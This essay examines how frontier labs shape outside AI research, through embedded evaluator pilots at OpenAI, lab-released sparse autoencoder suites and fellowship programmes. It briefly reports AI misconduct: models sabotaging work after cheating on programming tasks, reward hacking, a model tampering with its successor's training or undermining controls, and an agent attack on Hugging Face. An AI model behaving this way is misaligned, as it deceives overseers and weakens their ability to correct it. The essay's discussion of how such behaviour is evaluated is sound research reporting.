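Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains why testing a finished model shortly before its release isn't enough. A company may use a model internally long before releasing it, and a misaligned model could do serious harm during that time, for instance by tampering with the training of its successor. The risk also depends on the company's controls, such as whether it monitors every use of the model. Apollo argues that pre-release tests could not have caught the problem behind the summer's attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, because the problem arose much earlier in development.

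Outside interpretability researchers can compare Olmo's checkpoints after training, but only a lab's staff, or people the lab gives access, can examine a frontier model during training, when they could still stop the run or change the data. Only the lab can study how its own training tasks affect the model, as MacDiarmid and colleagues did when they traced a model's sabotage to its cheating on Anthropic's real programming tasks.

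Data from real usage matters most for studying rare behaviour. If a model does something alarming in one conversation in a million, an outsider who runs 10,000 tests has about a 1% chance of seeing it, while a company with 100 million conversations can expect about 100 cases. An outsider who tries to reproduce a real incident in an open model may also end up explaining a different fault with similar symptoms.

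### OpenAI's embedded assessments

Outside evaluators have worked with the labs for years, mostly by testing models before release. OpenAI has supported independent tests of early checkpoints since the launch of GPT-4, according to its November 2025 *strengthening safety with external testing*. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* argued in September 2026 that evaluators also needed access to a developer's staff, documents and internal systems. It recommended continuous assessments, with detailed public reports at least quarterly.

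On September 12, after the Hugging Face attack had alarmed the field and Anthropic had pledged to host embedded evaluators, Altman promised that OpenAI would give independent evaluators "employee-like access". Ten days later, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that the company had published its own principles for such work, including time to fix problems before evaluators publish them.

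On November 16, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced a pilot with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the most detailed public terms. For six weeks from early December, Transluce's staff will work at OpenAI and review its internal tests for deception, manipulation and reward hacking (scoring well on a task by cheating). They will have access to a handful of models, at least one of which OpenAI uses only internally. They will also have raw reasoning text, records of earlier training and test runs, and documents that set out the company's case for safety, but the terms don't mention activations.

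OpenAI has to approve the staff Transluce sends, and it decides whether to grant requests for more access. Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. Transluce accepts no payment, although OpenAI pays for the compute and provides the equipment. Transluce can take disagreements to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

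Transluce has editorial control over its report, but OpenAI can ask it to remove intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce can say publicly if such restrictions affected its conclusions. It cannot publish any results about internal-only models, though the committee will receive the complete report. This makes the access much less valuable to the public, because outsiders have no other way to study those models. Transluce writes that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. The two organisations plan to follow the pilot with a broader assessment in early 2027.

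Of the four assessors, only Goodfire has a brief that is mainly about interpretability. According to OpenAI's terms, quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), Goodfire will analyse the internals of models to help monitor and debug training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and will publish some of what it learns. The same article quotes the terms for METR, which will set its own priorities within the reinforcement learning run that OpenAI has selected. Six Apollo Research staff will spend four months investigating whether models try to undermine the controls on them or on their successors, according to Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026).

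### Objections to the terms

Several safety researchers told NPR that the pilot fell far short of Altman's promise (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety group Nightingale, objected that only two of the assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. Employees can point out what an evaluator has overlooked. If someone OpenAI has not pre-approved contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, which could discourage employees from sharing bad news.

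Tomek Korbak argued that auditors need an employee's access and should not be "hired to do a specific job". Korbak was unusually well informed, having been OpenAI's technical contact for two outside investigations of the Hugging Face attack. Korbak was also in open dispute with OpenAI, which had fired Korbak and two other safety staff that autumn.

OpenAI replied to NPR that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It added that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and seek official confirmation of what they hear informally. Its head of frontier assurances, Lama Ahmad, said the company was sharing some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use. Unreleased models are valuable and a leak could be dangerous, which are good reasons to start small, but they already applied in September, when Altman made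 the broader promise.

The dispute escalated in early December. *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, said OpenAI had reduced the assessment to "one part of one model's training". Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, said this mischaracterised the initial access and accused Apollo of trying to influence decisions while talks continued. Apollo had already said the terms did not meet its standards for a credible embedded evaluation, according to *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (EconoTimes, 2026).

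If Meinke is right about the scope, Apollo cannot establish the claims it planned to test, including that training gave models no incentive to undermine oversight. Finding such an incentive in one stage of training would disprove that claim, but confirming it would require checking every stage. If one of ten stages had created the incentive, and each was equally likely to be the one, an evaluator who saw only one stage would miss it nine times out of ten. Faisal quotes a Nightingale memo with the same conclusion about the access. OpenAI says this is only the initial access, so the assessment may still widen.

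### Checking a lab's claims and choosing one's own questions

Even with complete access, the assessors would not be fully independent researchers, because most of their work is to check what OpenAI believes about its own models. Apollo Research favours this design in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), which proposes that a developer state its safety claims and that evaluators try to verify or falsify them. This makes it harder for a company to satisfy its critics with vague assurances. If Apollo found a claim was false, OpenAI might have to change its training, and the outside work would have influenced the lab.

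But evaluators can test a claim only if someone has thought of it. Betley's team, for example, found emergent misalignment by accident. Nobody had claimed that models trained on insecure code would still behave well, because nobody had thought to doubt it. METR has more opportunity to make such discoveries than an evaluator with a fixed list of claims, but only within the run that OpenAI selected.

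Goodfire's position is different because it is mainly helping OpenAI's researchers with their work. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work, and a contractor normally follows the client's priorities. But Goodfire could introduce methods that OpenAI's staff would not have tried. It developed its data debugging on Olmo, where it could choose the question, the experiment and what to publish.

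The terms will also make outside influence harder to trace. If Transluce finds a fault in an internal-only model, it cannot publish the finding. If OpenAI then changed its training as a result, it would have followed an outside group, but the public would see at most a change in OpenAI's models.

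## Do tools and models released by labs free outside research or steer it?

Before outsiders can look for features in an open-weights model, somebody has to train SAEs or transcoders for it. Most of the largest collections come from the companies that make the models. A collection saves its users a lot of work, but it also makes one company's models, and one method, the easiest to study. Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope is the best case for weighing these two effects, because DeepMind published details of the resources needed to build it and outsiders used it to test SAEs, with results that disappointed DeepMind.

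### What DeepMind released

In July 2024 DeepMind released Gemma Scope, a collection of SAEs for its open-weights Gemma 2 models. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) reports more than 400 SAEs with over 30 million features in total, though many features probably overlap. DeepMind trained SAEs on the attention output, MLP output and residual stream of every layer in the two smaller models, which have about 2 and 9 billion parameters and 26 and 42 layers respectively. For the 27-billion-parameter model, it covered only the residual stream at three layers.

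The smallest dictionaries have about 16,000 features and the largest about a million. DeepMind released several versions of each SAE with different levels of sparsity, which brings the total to over 2,000. It also released transcoders for the smallest model.

In its announcement *Gemma Scope* (2024), Google DeepMind wrote that the high cost of sparse autoencoders (SAEs) was limiting research outside industry. Earlier SAE work on modern models had mostly covered a single layer, and some of the best known had used proprietary models whose internals outsiders could not access. DeepMind also wrote that it hoped to make Gemma 2 the best model family for open interpretability research, so it was open about wanting outsiders to work on its own models.

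The technical paper ends with a list of open problems by Neel Nanda. In some, he invites outsiders to challenge the method, for instance by testing whether SAEs really find the concepts a model uses. In others, he asks whether SAEs help with practical tasks when compared with fair baselines, such as steering vectors.

### What a release saves

How much Gemma Scope saves an outside group depends on how many SAEs the group needs. Consider one SAE with 131,072 features for Gemma 2 9B, whose residual stream has 3,584 numbers. The encoder and decoder each have 3,584 × 131,072 weights, or about 940 million together. Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per weight for each token, and DeepMind used 8 billion tokens:

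6 × 940 million × 8 billion ≈ 4.5 × 10¹⁹ operations

DeepMind processed each batch of 4,096 tokens in 45 milliseconds on eight TPUv3 chips, an older Google design. At that rate, the SAE's eight billion tokens (about 1.95 million batches) take about 24 hours, or 195 chip-hours.

A group that starts from scratch also has to run Gemma on the same text to get the activations. At two operations per parameter for each token, running half the model on 8 billion tokens takes about 7 × 10¹⁹ operations, more than training the SAE takes. At an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour, the two steps together would cost about $1,000.

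Training the whole suite takes far more compute. The same formula, applied to every size, layer and model in the paper, gives about 1.2 × 10²² operations for one version of each SAE. DeepMind released about five versions of each on average, which brings the total to about 6 × 10²². This agrees with DeepMind's statement that it used over 20% of GPT-3's training compute, which was about 3 × 10²³ operations. The same eight chips would need about three and a half years. At $2 per chip-hour, that would cost about $500,000, before storage, failed runs and salaries.

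Storage is another obstacle. Storing 8 billion activation vectors from one point in one layer of Gemma 2 9B takes more than 100 terabytes at four bytes per number. DeepMind stored about 20 pebibytes in all, roughly 200 times as much, because keeping activations for weeks was at least ten times cheaper than computing them again.

Outsiders can often manage with much less compute. For *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) at the University of Chicago trained SAEs for ten models, including Gemma 2 9B. Their SAEs for Gemma 2 9B had 14,336 features and were trained on 5 million activations, each used about 16 times. By the same formula, training one of them took about 900 times less compute than training DeepMind's SAE with 131,072 features. Gemma Scope therefore saves little for a group that needs one small SAE, but it matters far more to a group that wants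 to follow a computation through all 42 layers, which few outsiders could otherwise afford to do.

### What Gemma Scope 2 added

DeepMind released a successor, Gemma Scope 2, in December 2025, 18 days after announcing its move to pragmatic interpretability. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), producing it involved training over a trillion parameters and storing about 110 petabytes of data, about five times as much data as for the first release. Gemma Scope 2 covers every layer of the base and chat versions of all five sizes of Gemma 3, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. For chat models, the first release had included SAEs for only three layers of one model.

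The other main addition was a set of tools for following computations across layers. In *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) trained transcoders for every layer and cross-layer transcoders for the two smallest models. They also trained crosscoders, which are SAEs that cover several layers and can detect a single feature spread across them.

Many of these methods came from elsewhere. Anthropic introduced crosscoders and cross-layer transcoders. The team fine-tuned some of the SAEs using a method from Dan Braun, Lee Sharkey and colleagues, who worked outside the frontier labs. Their method trains an SAE to preserve the model's predictions as well as its activations.

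In *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, the team acknowledged that it had lowered the priority of fundamental research on SAEs, but hoped the suite would still be useful to others. Its new list of open problems accordingly no longer includes a section on improving SAEs, and McDougall and colleagues write that they are "less excited" about research into new SAE designs. They put more emphasis on explaining strange behaviour, including emergent misalignment.

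DeepMind released its largest set of SAEs after the team had lost much of its interest in improving SAEs. Anyone who uses the set to design a better SAE may be working on a problem DeepMind no longer considers important. Using it to investigate a model's behaviour fits DeepMind's current priorities much better.

### Releases from other developers

Other groups have also released suites. He, Shu and colleagues (2024) published 256 SAEs for Llama 3.1 8B in *Llama Scope*, less than three months after Gemma Scope appeared. The team, based mainly at Fudan University in China, aimed partly to save others from retraining the same SAEs. Academics can therefore produce a full suite for a model they did not train, at least if the model is of moderate size.

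In *Qwen-Scope* (2026), which covers seven of the company's models, Alibaba's Qwen team presents sparse autoencoders (SAEs) as tools for developing models as well as studying them. In one example, a model switched to Chinese partway through an English answer. The researchers found a strongly active feature for Chinese text, and suppressing it kept the answer in English. According to Alibaba Cloud, the team trained the SAEs on 500 million tokens, a sixteenth as many as DeepMind used for most SAE sizes in Gemma Scope.

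A month later, another group filled some of the gaps in Qwen-Scope, which covers mostly base models and only the residual stream. For *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), the group trained SAEs on the chat versions of Qwen3 and added the attention and MLP outputs. They used public text because Alibaba had trained its SAEs on proprietary data. DeepMind had also used proprietary data, so outsiders can use both companies' SAEs but can't exactly repeat the training.

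| Suite | Released | Models | What the SAEs cover | Main training text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind | July 2024 | Gemma 2 2B and 9B, part of 27B | Residual stream, attention and MLP | Proprietary |
| Llama Scope, Fudan University | October 2024 | Llama 3.1 8B | Residual stream, attention and MLP | Public |
| Gemma Scope 2, Google DeepMind | December 2025 | All sizes of Gemma 3 | Residual stream, attention and MLP | Proprietary |
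| Qwen-Scope, Alibaba | May 2026 | Seven Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models | Residual stream | Proprietary |
| Qwen3-Instruct SAEs | June 2026 | Chat versions of Qwen3 | Residual stream, attention and MLP | Public |

Anthropic has mostly released methods, since outsiders cannot access Claude's weights. Anthropic fellows wrote the circuit-tracer library, which works on open models. It originally depended on DeepMind's Gemma Scope, which supplied the transcoders for its Gemma graphs (*Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools*, Anthropic, 2025). DeepMind had based those transcoders on the design by Dunefsky and colleagues, so an idea developed through MATS reached Anthropic's public tool via DeepMind's release.

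Anthropic released code for the Jacobian lens, and within about a week Neuronpedia provided ready-made lenses for 36 open models, the largest of which was Llama 70B. In its *Jacobian Lens* post, Neuronpedia asked readers to contribute lenses for other models. *jspace lenses* shares an outsider's lenses for five Gemma and Qwen models. The code mattered more than the ready-made files because fitting a lens takes much less compute than training a suite of SAEs.

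OpenAI has released SAEs for GPT-2 and, more unusually, models it trained to be easy to interpret. Most of these models' parameters are zero, so each neuron connects to few others and the circuits are often simple enough to draw on a whiteboard. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, a member of the OpenAI team describes such models as "extremely expensive to train and deploy" and doubts that anyone will use the method to train frontier models directly. Outsiders can study models they could hardly afford to train themselves, but their findings may not apply to ordinary models.

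### How much do outsiders use the releases?

Public statistics give only a rough idea of how much these tools are used. Hugging Face does not track downloads for the landing page of Google's *Gemma Scope 2*, and that page contains no SAEs. Circuit-tracer had about 2,200 GitHub stars two months after its creation, according to sourcepulse's *circuit-tracer*. Many people noticed it quickly, but stars are bookmarks and don't measure use.

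Citation counts are also hard to interpret. The Qwen team cites Gemma Scope as background for its own suite, while Delisle and Tan cite it because they tested its SAEs. Each counts as one citation, so it is more useful to look at what particular studies did.

The most important uses of Gemma Scope were AxBench and the probing study by Kantamneni and colleagues, which both tested its SAEs in early 2025. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) later built on Gemma Scope 2. Both of DeepMind's lists of open problems include the question of what fine-tuning does to a model's internals.

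The AxBench steering comparison was also on DeepMind's 2024 list, so DeepMind had both publicly posed the question and supplied the SAEs that the Stanford team used to answer it. The list may not have prompted the study, because comparing a new method with a simpler one is obvious. But AxBench would have been much harder if the Stanford team had needed to train good SAEs first, and a poor result could then have reflected poor training.

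### Do studies cluster on the released models?

Interpretability research concentrated on a few models well before the large suites appeared. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) reports that the vast majority of work had covered one type of image model and text models based on BERT or GPT. Google released BERT and OpenAI released GPT-2, so companies were already influencing what outsiders studied by choosing which models to publish.

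A benchmark built around familiar models gives researchers another reason to use them, which can prolong this concentration. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, uses GPT-2 Small, Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 0.5B, chosen partly for their prominence in the field. The first three already had public SAEs. The paper notes that researchers had studied GPT-2 Small extensively but not Qwen 2.5, so including Qwen helps counter the concentration.

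Circuit tracing provides more direct evidence that releases affect which models researchers study. When Anthropic released its library, users could trace circuits only in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, the models with suitable transcoders. In August 2025, Lin announced that Neuronpedia was expanding beyond Gemma 2 2B because Anthropic's fellows had trained transcoders for Qwen3 4B. Since January 2026, the library has supported almost any open language model, but someone still has to train the transcoders for each one.

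None of this shows how much a release changes research overall. Gemma 2 2B is small, fairly capable and free to download, so many people would have studied it even without Gemma Scope. A better test would compare the number of papers on Gemma 2 before and after July 2024 with the numbers for similar models that had no such tools.

Outside releases can have the same effect on lab researchers, as when Shone and Dunlap worked on the Llama model that Transluce had described.

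### Do results carry over to other models?

Clustering matters because findings on one model may not apply to others. Trott (2025) argues in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* that the field has no clear principles for deciding when findings will transfer. Trott studied attention heads that attend to the previous token in Pythia models trained from different random starting points. These heads developed in much the same way in every model, but their location in the network was less consistent. Claims about what kinds of components a model will learn may therefore apply more widely than claims about their location.

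Delisle and Tan found a problem that someone working only on Gemma 2 could easily have missed. In many models, a few activations are far larger than the rest, so most of the variation in the residual stream lies along a single direction. An SAE can then get an excellent score by reconstructing that direction, even if it does much worse on everything else.

Suppose one direction accounts for 97% of the variation, and an SAE reconstructs it perfectly but misses 15% of the rest. The total error is 0.03 × 0.15 = 0.0045, so the SAE appears to explain 99.55% of the variation. In Qwen 2.5 7B, SAEs that explained 99.96% of the total variation missed 33% of the variation outside the dominant direction.

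Delisle and Tan also trained SAEs several times on each model and checked whether the 50 features that most affected the model's predictions appeared again in another run. In GPT-2, Qwen 2.5 7B and three Pythia models, on average at least 43 of the 50 did not reappear, because each run had rebuilt the dominant direction from a different combination of features. But in Gemma 2 2B and 9B, where that direction is less dominant, 87% and 92% of the top features reappeared. Someone who ran this check only on Gemma 2 would have concluded that the most important features are very reliable.

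Excluding features that partly point along the dominant direction mostly fixed the ranking. Delisle and Tan tested this by using the top features to change whether a model preferred "is" or "are". In Pythia 1.4B, the fix raised the success rate from 0% to 32%. In Gemma 2 2B, the rate was 64–65% with or without the fix, so a researcher using only Gemma would have had little reason to look for one.

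### Can outsiders use a release to contradict its maker?

A company could steer research by releasing tools that make its own methods look good. But outsiders can also use those tools to check the company's claims, as the Stanford team did with AxBench.

Delisle and Tan also tested published SAE suites for the problem with the dominant direction. In Gemma Scope 2, the typical error outside that direction was 2.1 times the overall error, so the usual score made the SAEs look considerably better than they were. The ratio was close to 1 in the original Gemma Scope and about 99 in Qwen-Scope.

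The Qwen result also shows why documentation matters. Alibaba's team had removed extremely large activations during training but had not published the cutoff. Delisle and Tan tried three cutoffs, each of which removed about 0.8% of activations at the layers they tested, and the ratio fell to about 1.03. The SAEs worked much better on the kind of activations they had been trained on, and anyone who applied them to every token without knowing this could get misleading results.

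Both AxBench and Delisle and Tan studied SAEs, a method that labs had done much to promote, so these studies don't show that releases leave outsiders free to choose any question. The releases made it easier to reach a negative conclusion about SAEs, but they gave no comparable help to researchers who thought from the start that another approach was better.

The best reply to the concern that Gemma Scope steered outside researchers is that they would have had no more help without it. The release made one kind of project much cheaper without changing the cost of others. It also let small groups study models and layers they would otherwise have ignored. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) left transcoder training out of their *circuit-tracer* library partly because it was so expensive, so the library depends on transcoders that someone else has paid to train.

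Lab releases therefore probably influence which models and methods outside researchers choose more than what they conclude. The effect is strongest for projects that need tools at every layer, since few groups can afford to make their own. It is weakest for work on lenses, steering vectors and single neurons, where researchers can easily switch to another open model.

### The tools that labs use from outside

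A set of SAEs is a collection of large files of numbers. People need software to load them, connect them to a model and see what each feature responds to. Outsiders built much of this software, and labs now use it to make their own releases accessible. Four tools matter most here:

- TransformerLens lets researchers record and change the activations of open language models. Neel Nanda and Joseph Bloom built it, starting in 2022.
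- nnsight does a similar job for a wider range of models. NDIF, the research facility that David Bau directs, created it.
- SAELens is a library for training and using SAEs. It belongs to Decode Research, and David Chanin leads its development.
- Neuronpedia, also from Decode Research, is a website where people can search for features, see the text that activates them and test their effects without writing code.

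Anthropic's circuit-tracer is an example of a lab release that depends on these tools. It uses TransformerLens by default to read and change activations, with nnsight as the alternative. Hanna and colleagues added ways to reduce memory use so that the library could handle models with up to 14 billion parameters, compared with 2 billion in earlier open-source work. Decode Research connected the library to Neuronpedia, and Lin (2025) describes this work in *Circuit Tracer + New Auto-Interp Method* as the site's first collaboration with Anthropic.

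Google DeepMind relied on Decode's tools for both Gemma Scope releases. Lieberum and colleagues thank Bloom, Johnny Lin and Curt Tigges for building the interactive demonstration and helping with educational materials. In the model card for *Gemma Scope 2*, Google tells users to load its SAEs with SAELens. OpenAI's sparse models are also on Neuronpedia, as the site's *Weight-Sparse Transformers Have Interpretable Circuits* shows.

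Support for these tools comes from several sources. The US National Science Foundation funds NDIF, Anthropic's fellowship programme supported the work on circuit-tracer, and volunteers have contributed fixes to SAELens. In *Assistant Axis, Gemma Scope 2, SAELens, New Circuit Tracing, and NNsight* (Chanin, Hanna and colleagues, 2026), Neuronpedia thanks several developers for giving their time and resources.

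The labs could replace outside software with their own. DeepMind wrote and released a library, Mishax, for the work behind Gemma Scope, and Anthropic needs internal tools to study Claude. Using outside software saves the labs work and lets them reach people who already know how to use it. Outside developers do lead in this respect, but they influence how researchers work more than which questions they ask.

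Access to a very large lab release can also depend on a small organisation. Nearly six weeks after DeepMind released Gemma Scope 2, Neuronpedia was still preparing the pages and feature descriptions for some of the models. Researchers who could write code already had the SAEs, but those who relied on Neuronpedia's website had to wait.

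## Do shared people, mentors and funders make the two sides one field?

The labs and outside researchers share people as well as software. Many outsiders learned interpretability from a supervisor at a lab, and many later took a job at one, so much recent work doesn't belong clearly to either side. University researchers who study language are the main exception. They were examining the internals of language models before most of today's community formed, and some complain that the newcomers have ignored their work.

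### How the two main fellowships work

MATS, the mentoring programme behind several of the papers discussed so far, is an independent charity. *Advance your career in AI alignment & security* reports 631 participants since late 2021. The summer 2026 round was the largest, with 120 fellows and 100 mentors, according to MATS. Each fellow spends 10 to 12 weeks on a project in a stream, a group that one or more mentors run around a research agenda. Fellows can then apply for another 6 to 12 months of funding, and about 80% of recent applicants got it.

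Mentors choose projects in different ways. In one cybersecurity stream, fellows are assigned a direction and choose the tactics. In another, the mentor proposes several projects but also listens to the fellows' ideas. In what MATS calls the megastream, Anthropic runs a session where dozens of researchers from Anthropic, OpenAI, the non-profit Redwood Research and elsewhere pitch projects. Fellows have about a week to try some out before they state their preferences. Whoever pitched a project becomes its primary mentor and makes the main decisions about its milestones.

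MATS does not appear to publish the share of its mentors who work at frontier labs, but a single lab employee can have a lot of influence. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind had worked with about 60 scholars by 2026, close to a tenth of all participants if the two counts cover the same people. For the round that began in January 2026, he planned to give about 32 applicants an online trial and accept about eight of them.

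Anthropic reports that its Fellows Program began in early 2025 and has had more than 200 participants. Mentors pitch ideas to the fellows, who choose one and develop it with the mentor. In an advertisement for the 2026 rounds, Anthropic said that projects should fit its research priorities and that fellows would mainly use open models and public services.

| | MATS | Anthropic Fellows Program |
|---|---|---|
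| Who pays | MATS, from grants and donations | Anthropic |
| Stipend | $1,250 a week, plus housing and meals | $3,850 a week |
| Compute | $2,000 a week | About $15,000 a month |
| Length | 10–12 weeks, with a possible extension | 4 months |
| Who supervises | Staff of labs, non-profits and other organisations | Mainly Anthropic staff |
| Who proposes projects | Depends on the mentor | Mainly Anthropic mentors |

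### Is a fellow's paper independent?

Anthropic provides its fellows with money, a supervisor and usually the idea. It sometimes publishes the result too, as in June 2026, when its research updates included a fellowship project on sparse autoencoders (SAEs). Anthropic told applicants to its first round that fellows would not officially be its employees. All of this work is therefore independent by employment, but employment is a poor guide to who leads. Unless the fellow brought the idea, a fellowship paper is better evidence of what Anthropic wanted to know than of what outsiders wanted to know. Outsiders can still check such work more easily than research on Claude, because most fellows use models that anyone can download.

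MATS papers have to be classified case by case, because a charity pays for them and the mentor may work anywhere. The best guide is where the idea came from. Nina Panickssery first proposed looking for a refusal direction as a MATS fellow, so that question came from outside the labs, although a DeepMind researcher supervised the resulting paper. Jacob Dunefsky began working on transcoders after a discussion with Anthropic's Joshua Batson, so a lab influenced the question even though no lab employed Dunefsky.

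The activation oracles project has a stronger claim to independence than the other two because it had a mentor from outside the labs, Owain Evans. But Evans also works with lab staff. Anthropic lists Evans as a mentor on a fellowship project about subliminal learning, in which one model picks up another's traits from apparently unrelated data.

Few papers record who proposed the project. One sentence about that would often be more informative than the list of affiliations.

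### How questions travel with people

Nanda co-wrote papers at Anthropic, left to work independently, and then joined Google DeepMind, where he runs the mechanistic interpretability team. As an independent researcher, he started TransformerLens and explained the puzzle about Othello-GPT. Both count as outside work, but he had already learned Anthropic's way of studying transformers.

Lee Sharkey has stayed outside the frontier labs, working on SAEs at Conjecture, supervising the 2023 outside paper on them from Apollo Research, and now serving as a principal investigator at Goodfire. Sharkey's research agenda has changed over that time. In MATS's *Lee Sharkey, Lucius Bushnaq*, the two mentors tell applicants that projects should at least draw on ideas such as parameter decomposition, which breaks a network's weights, rather than its activations, into simpler parts. A mentor outside the labs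 can therefore set newcomers' questions much as a mentor inside one can.

Some people go from fellow to mentor within a few years. Panickssery was a MATS fellow in summer 2023 under Evan Hubinger of Anthropic. She then joined Anthropic, which by early 2026 listed her as a potential mentor for new fellows. Arthur Conmy went through MATS and has worked at Redwood Research and Google DeepMind. He offers to interview participants in Nanda's trial whom Nanda could not take on (MATS, *Arthur Conmy*).

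Lab mentors have also helped to create outside organisations. Marius Hobbhahn, another of Hubinger's fellows, now runs Apollo Research and says the organisation "almost certainly would not have happened without MATS". Apollo's public dispute with OpenAI over access suggests that training under a lab employee does not always make people defer to labs, although the dispute was not with Hubinger's employer, Anthropic.

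### Where the workspace paper's authors came from

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Anthropic's July 2026 paper on the Jacobian lens, has sixteen authors. At least six had published interpretability research before they first published with Anthropic.

| Author | Earlier work | Connection to a lab at the time |
|---|---|---|
| Wes Gurnee | Refusal direction, 2024 | Supervisor at Google DeepMind |
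| Subhash Kantamneni | Tests of SAE probes, 2025 | Two co-authors at Google DeepMind |
| Anna Soligo | Directions for emergent misalignment, 2025 | MATS mentors at Google DeepMind |
| Paul Bogdan | Which steps of a model's reasoning matter most, 2025 | MATS mentors at Google DeepMind |
| Runjin Chen | Persona vectors, 2025 | Anthropic fellow |
| Mateusz Piotrowski | The circuit-tracer library, 2025 | Anthropic fellow |

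All six had worked with lab staff before they joined the team. Four had worked with people at Google DeepMind, which in effect helped train researchers for a competitor. Piotrowski's mentors as a fellow were Emmanuel Ameisen and Jack Lindsey, who both co-authored the workspace paper.

Others had longer records in industry or came from different sciences. Adam Pearce had co-written a 2021 study of BERT at Google. Lindsey, Nicholas Sofroniew and Isaac Kauvar had all done academic neuroscience research, and Batson had worked at a biomedical research institute. Seven of the sixteen, including Gurnee, Pearce, Ben Thompson and David Abrahams, had already co-written *Circuit Tracing* in 2025, according to Goodfire's author list.

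According to the paper, Gurnee and Lindsey conceived the lens, and Piotrowski and Gurnee wrote the first version of the code. Lindsey and Sofroniew proposed the experiments that connect it to global workspace theory. Both have a background in neuroscience, the field the theory comes from, and this probably influenced their proposal.

But the authors developed the lens at Anthropic, on Anthropic's models, after most of them had spent some time there, so it would be wrong to credit it to their former universities and mentors. The authors brought the ability to see that the question was worth asking, and a lab can hire people for that ability without adopting any particular outside idea.

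According to the paper's acknowledgements, Nanda, Evans, Tom McGrath of Goodfire and Josh Engels, who had co-written DeepMind's announcement of its pragmatic approach, all gave feedback on earlier versions. Because these researchers read each other's drafts, publication dates are a poor guide to who influenced whom.

### Do labs absorb outside ideas or drain the outside?

On one reading, hiring is how outside ideas reach the labs. Kantamneni found where SAEs fail and then helped Anthropic build an alternative. Hoagy Cunningham worked on the first outside paper on SAEs in language models and later co-wrote *Circuit Tracing*. People like this know things that rarely get into papers, such as which experiments failed and why. At a lab they also have more compute and can test their ideas on a frontier model.

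On the other reading, labs hire away the people who would have led outside research. More than 35% of fellows from past rounds later joined Anthropic full-time. Recruitment is part of the design, since the advertisement for the 2026 rounds sought people interested in a full-time role at Anthropic. MATS likewise tells applicants to Anthropic's stream that participants often end up at Anthropic, Redwood Research or OpenAI. Once these researchers join a lab, their new ideas count as the lab's. If they had stayed outside, some would have supervised students, who might have worked on questions that no lab had chosen.

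Research groups outside the frontier labs still have a supply of people. Ryan Kidd, who helps run MATS, wrote while raising funds for 2026 that 10% of its pre-2025 alumni had founded AI safety organisations or teams. Joseph Bloom, a former scholar of Nanda's who wrote the SAELens library, now heads a team at the UK government's AI Security Institute.

But the newcomers are often inexperienced. In one MATS round, five of Nanda's eight scholars had done very little interpretability before. Nanda looks for promise over credentials, so his group may be unusual. Still, a new fellow cannot immediately replace someone who has spent three years learning which problems are worth attempting.

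Outside groups probably find it harder to replace experienced supervisors than researchers. Lab employees can supervise instead, as Nanda has for dozens of people, but they then help choose the problems. Hiring by labs could therefore weaken outside leadership even as the number of outside papers grows. The severity depends on what the people hired would otherwise have done. Some might have left interpretability for better-paid work, in which case the labs kept them in the field.

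### Shared lists of problems

Researchers on both sides also choose projects from the same published lists. Nanda posted *200 Concrete Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* in December 2022, while he was independent. He wrote this series of posts for newcomers, sorting the problems by topic and rating their difficulty. Many needed only very small models. Many of the problems, including some on superposition and circuits in toy language models, grew out of work that Anthropic had published in the previous two years.

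*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) had a much broader group of authors than Nanda's list. Sharkey led about thirty people, including Batson and Lindsey from Anthropic, Nanda from Google DeepMind, David Bau from Northeastern University, and researchers from several non-profits. The paper set out what the field as a whole had to resolve, such as how to divide a network into the right parts and how to tell whether an explanation is correct, rather than giving beginners something to try as Nanda's list had. It also covered practical uses and policy questions.

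A joint list makes it harder to say who posed a question. Suppose a university group publishes a solution to one of the problems in 2026 and Anthropic takes up the subject a month later. Anthropic would appear to be following outsiders, even though its researchers had signed a paper calling the problem important a year earlier. The university group would still deserve credit for the solution.

Nanda's lists of research problems took a similar form whether or not he worked for a lab. He wrote the first as an independent researcher and another in 2024 for DeepMind's Gemma Scope. Both invited outsiders to work on problems he considered important. Only the later list counts as a lab setting the agenda, although he chose the problems in both.

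### Who pays for outside work

Charities pay for much of the outside research on AI safety. The largest is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, and Kidd describes MATS as "well-funded" by it. At $40,800 for each additional fellow, 120 MATS fellows would cost about $4.9 million. Saphra and Wiegreffe note that charities linked to effective altruism, a movement that aims to do as much good as possible with limited resources, have given millions of dollars for mechanistic interpretability. Public money also pays for some of the work, including Bau's shared research facility.

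Some of the main donors have financial ties to Anthropic. Most of Coefficient Giving's money comes from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, and Moskovitz was an early investor in the company. So was Jaan Tallinn, who funds AI safety grants through the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Staff also move between these organisations. According to Kidd, a former member of the MATS team went on to manage Anthropic's external partnerships on AI safety.

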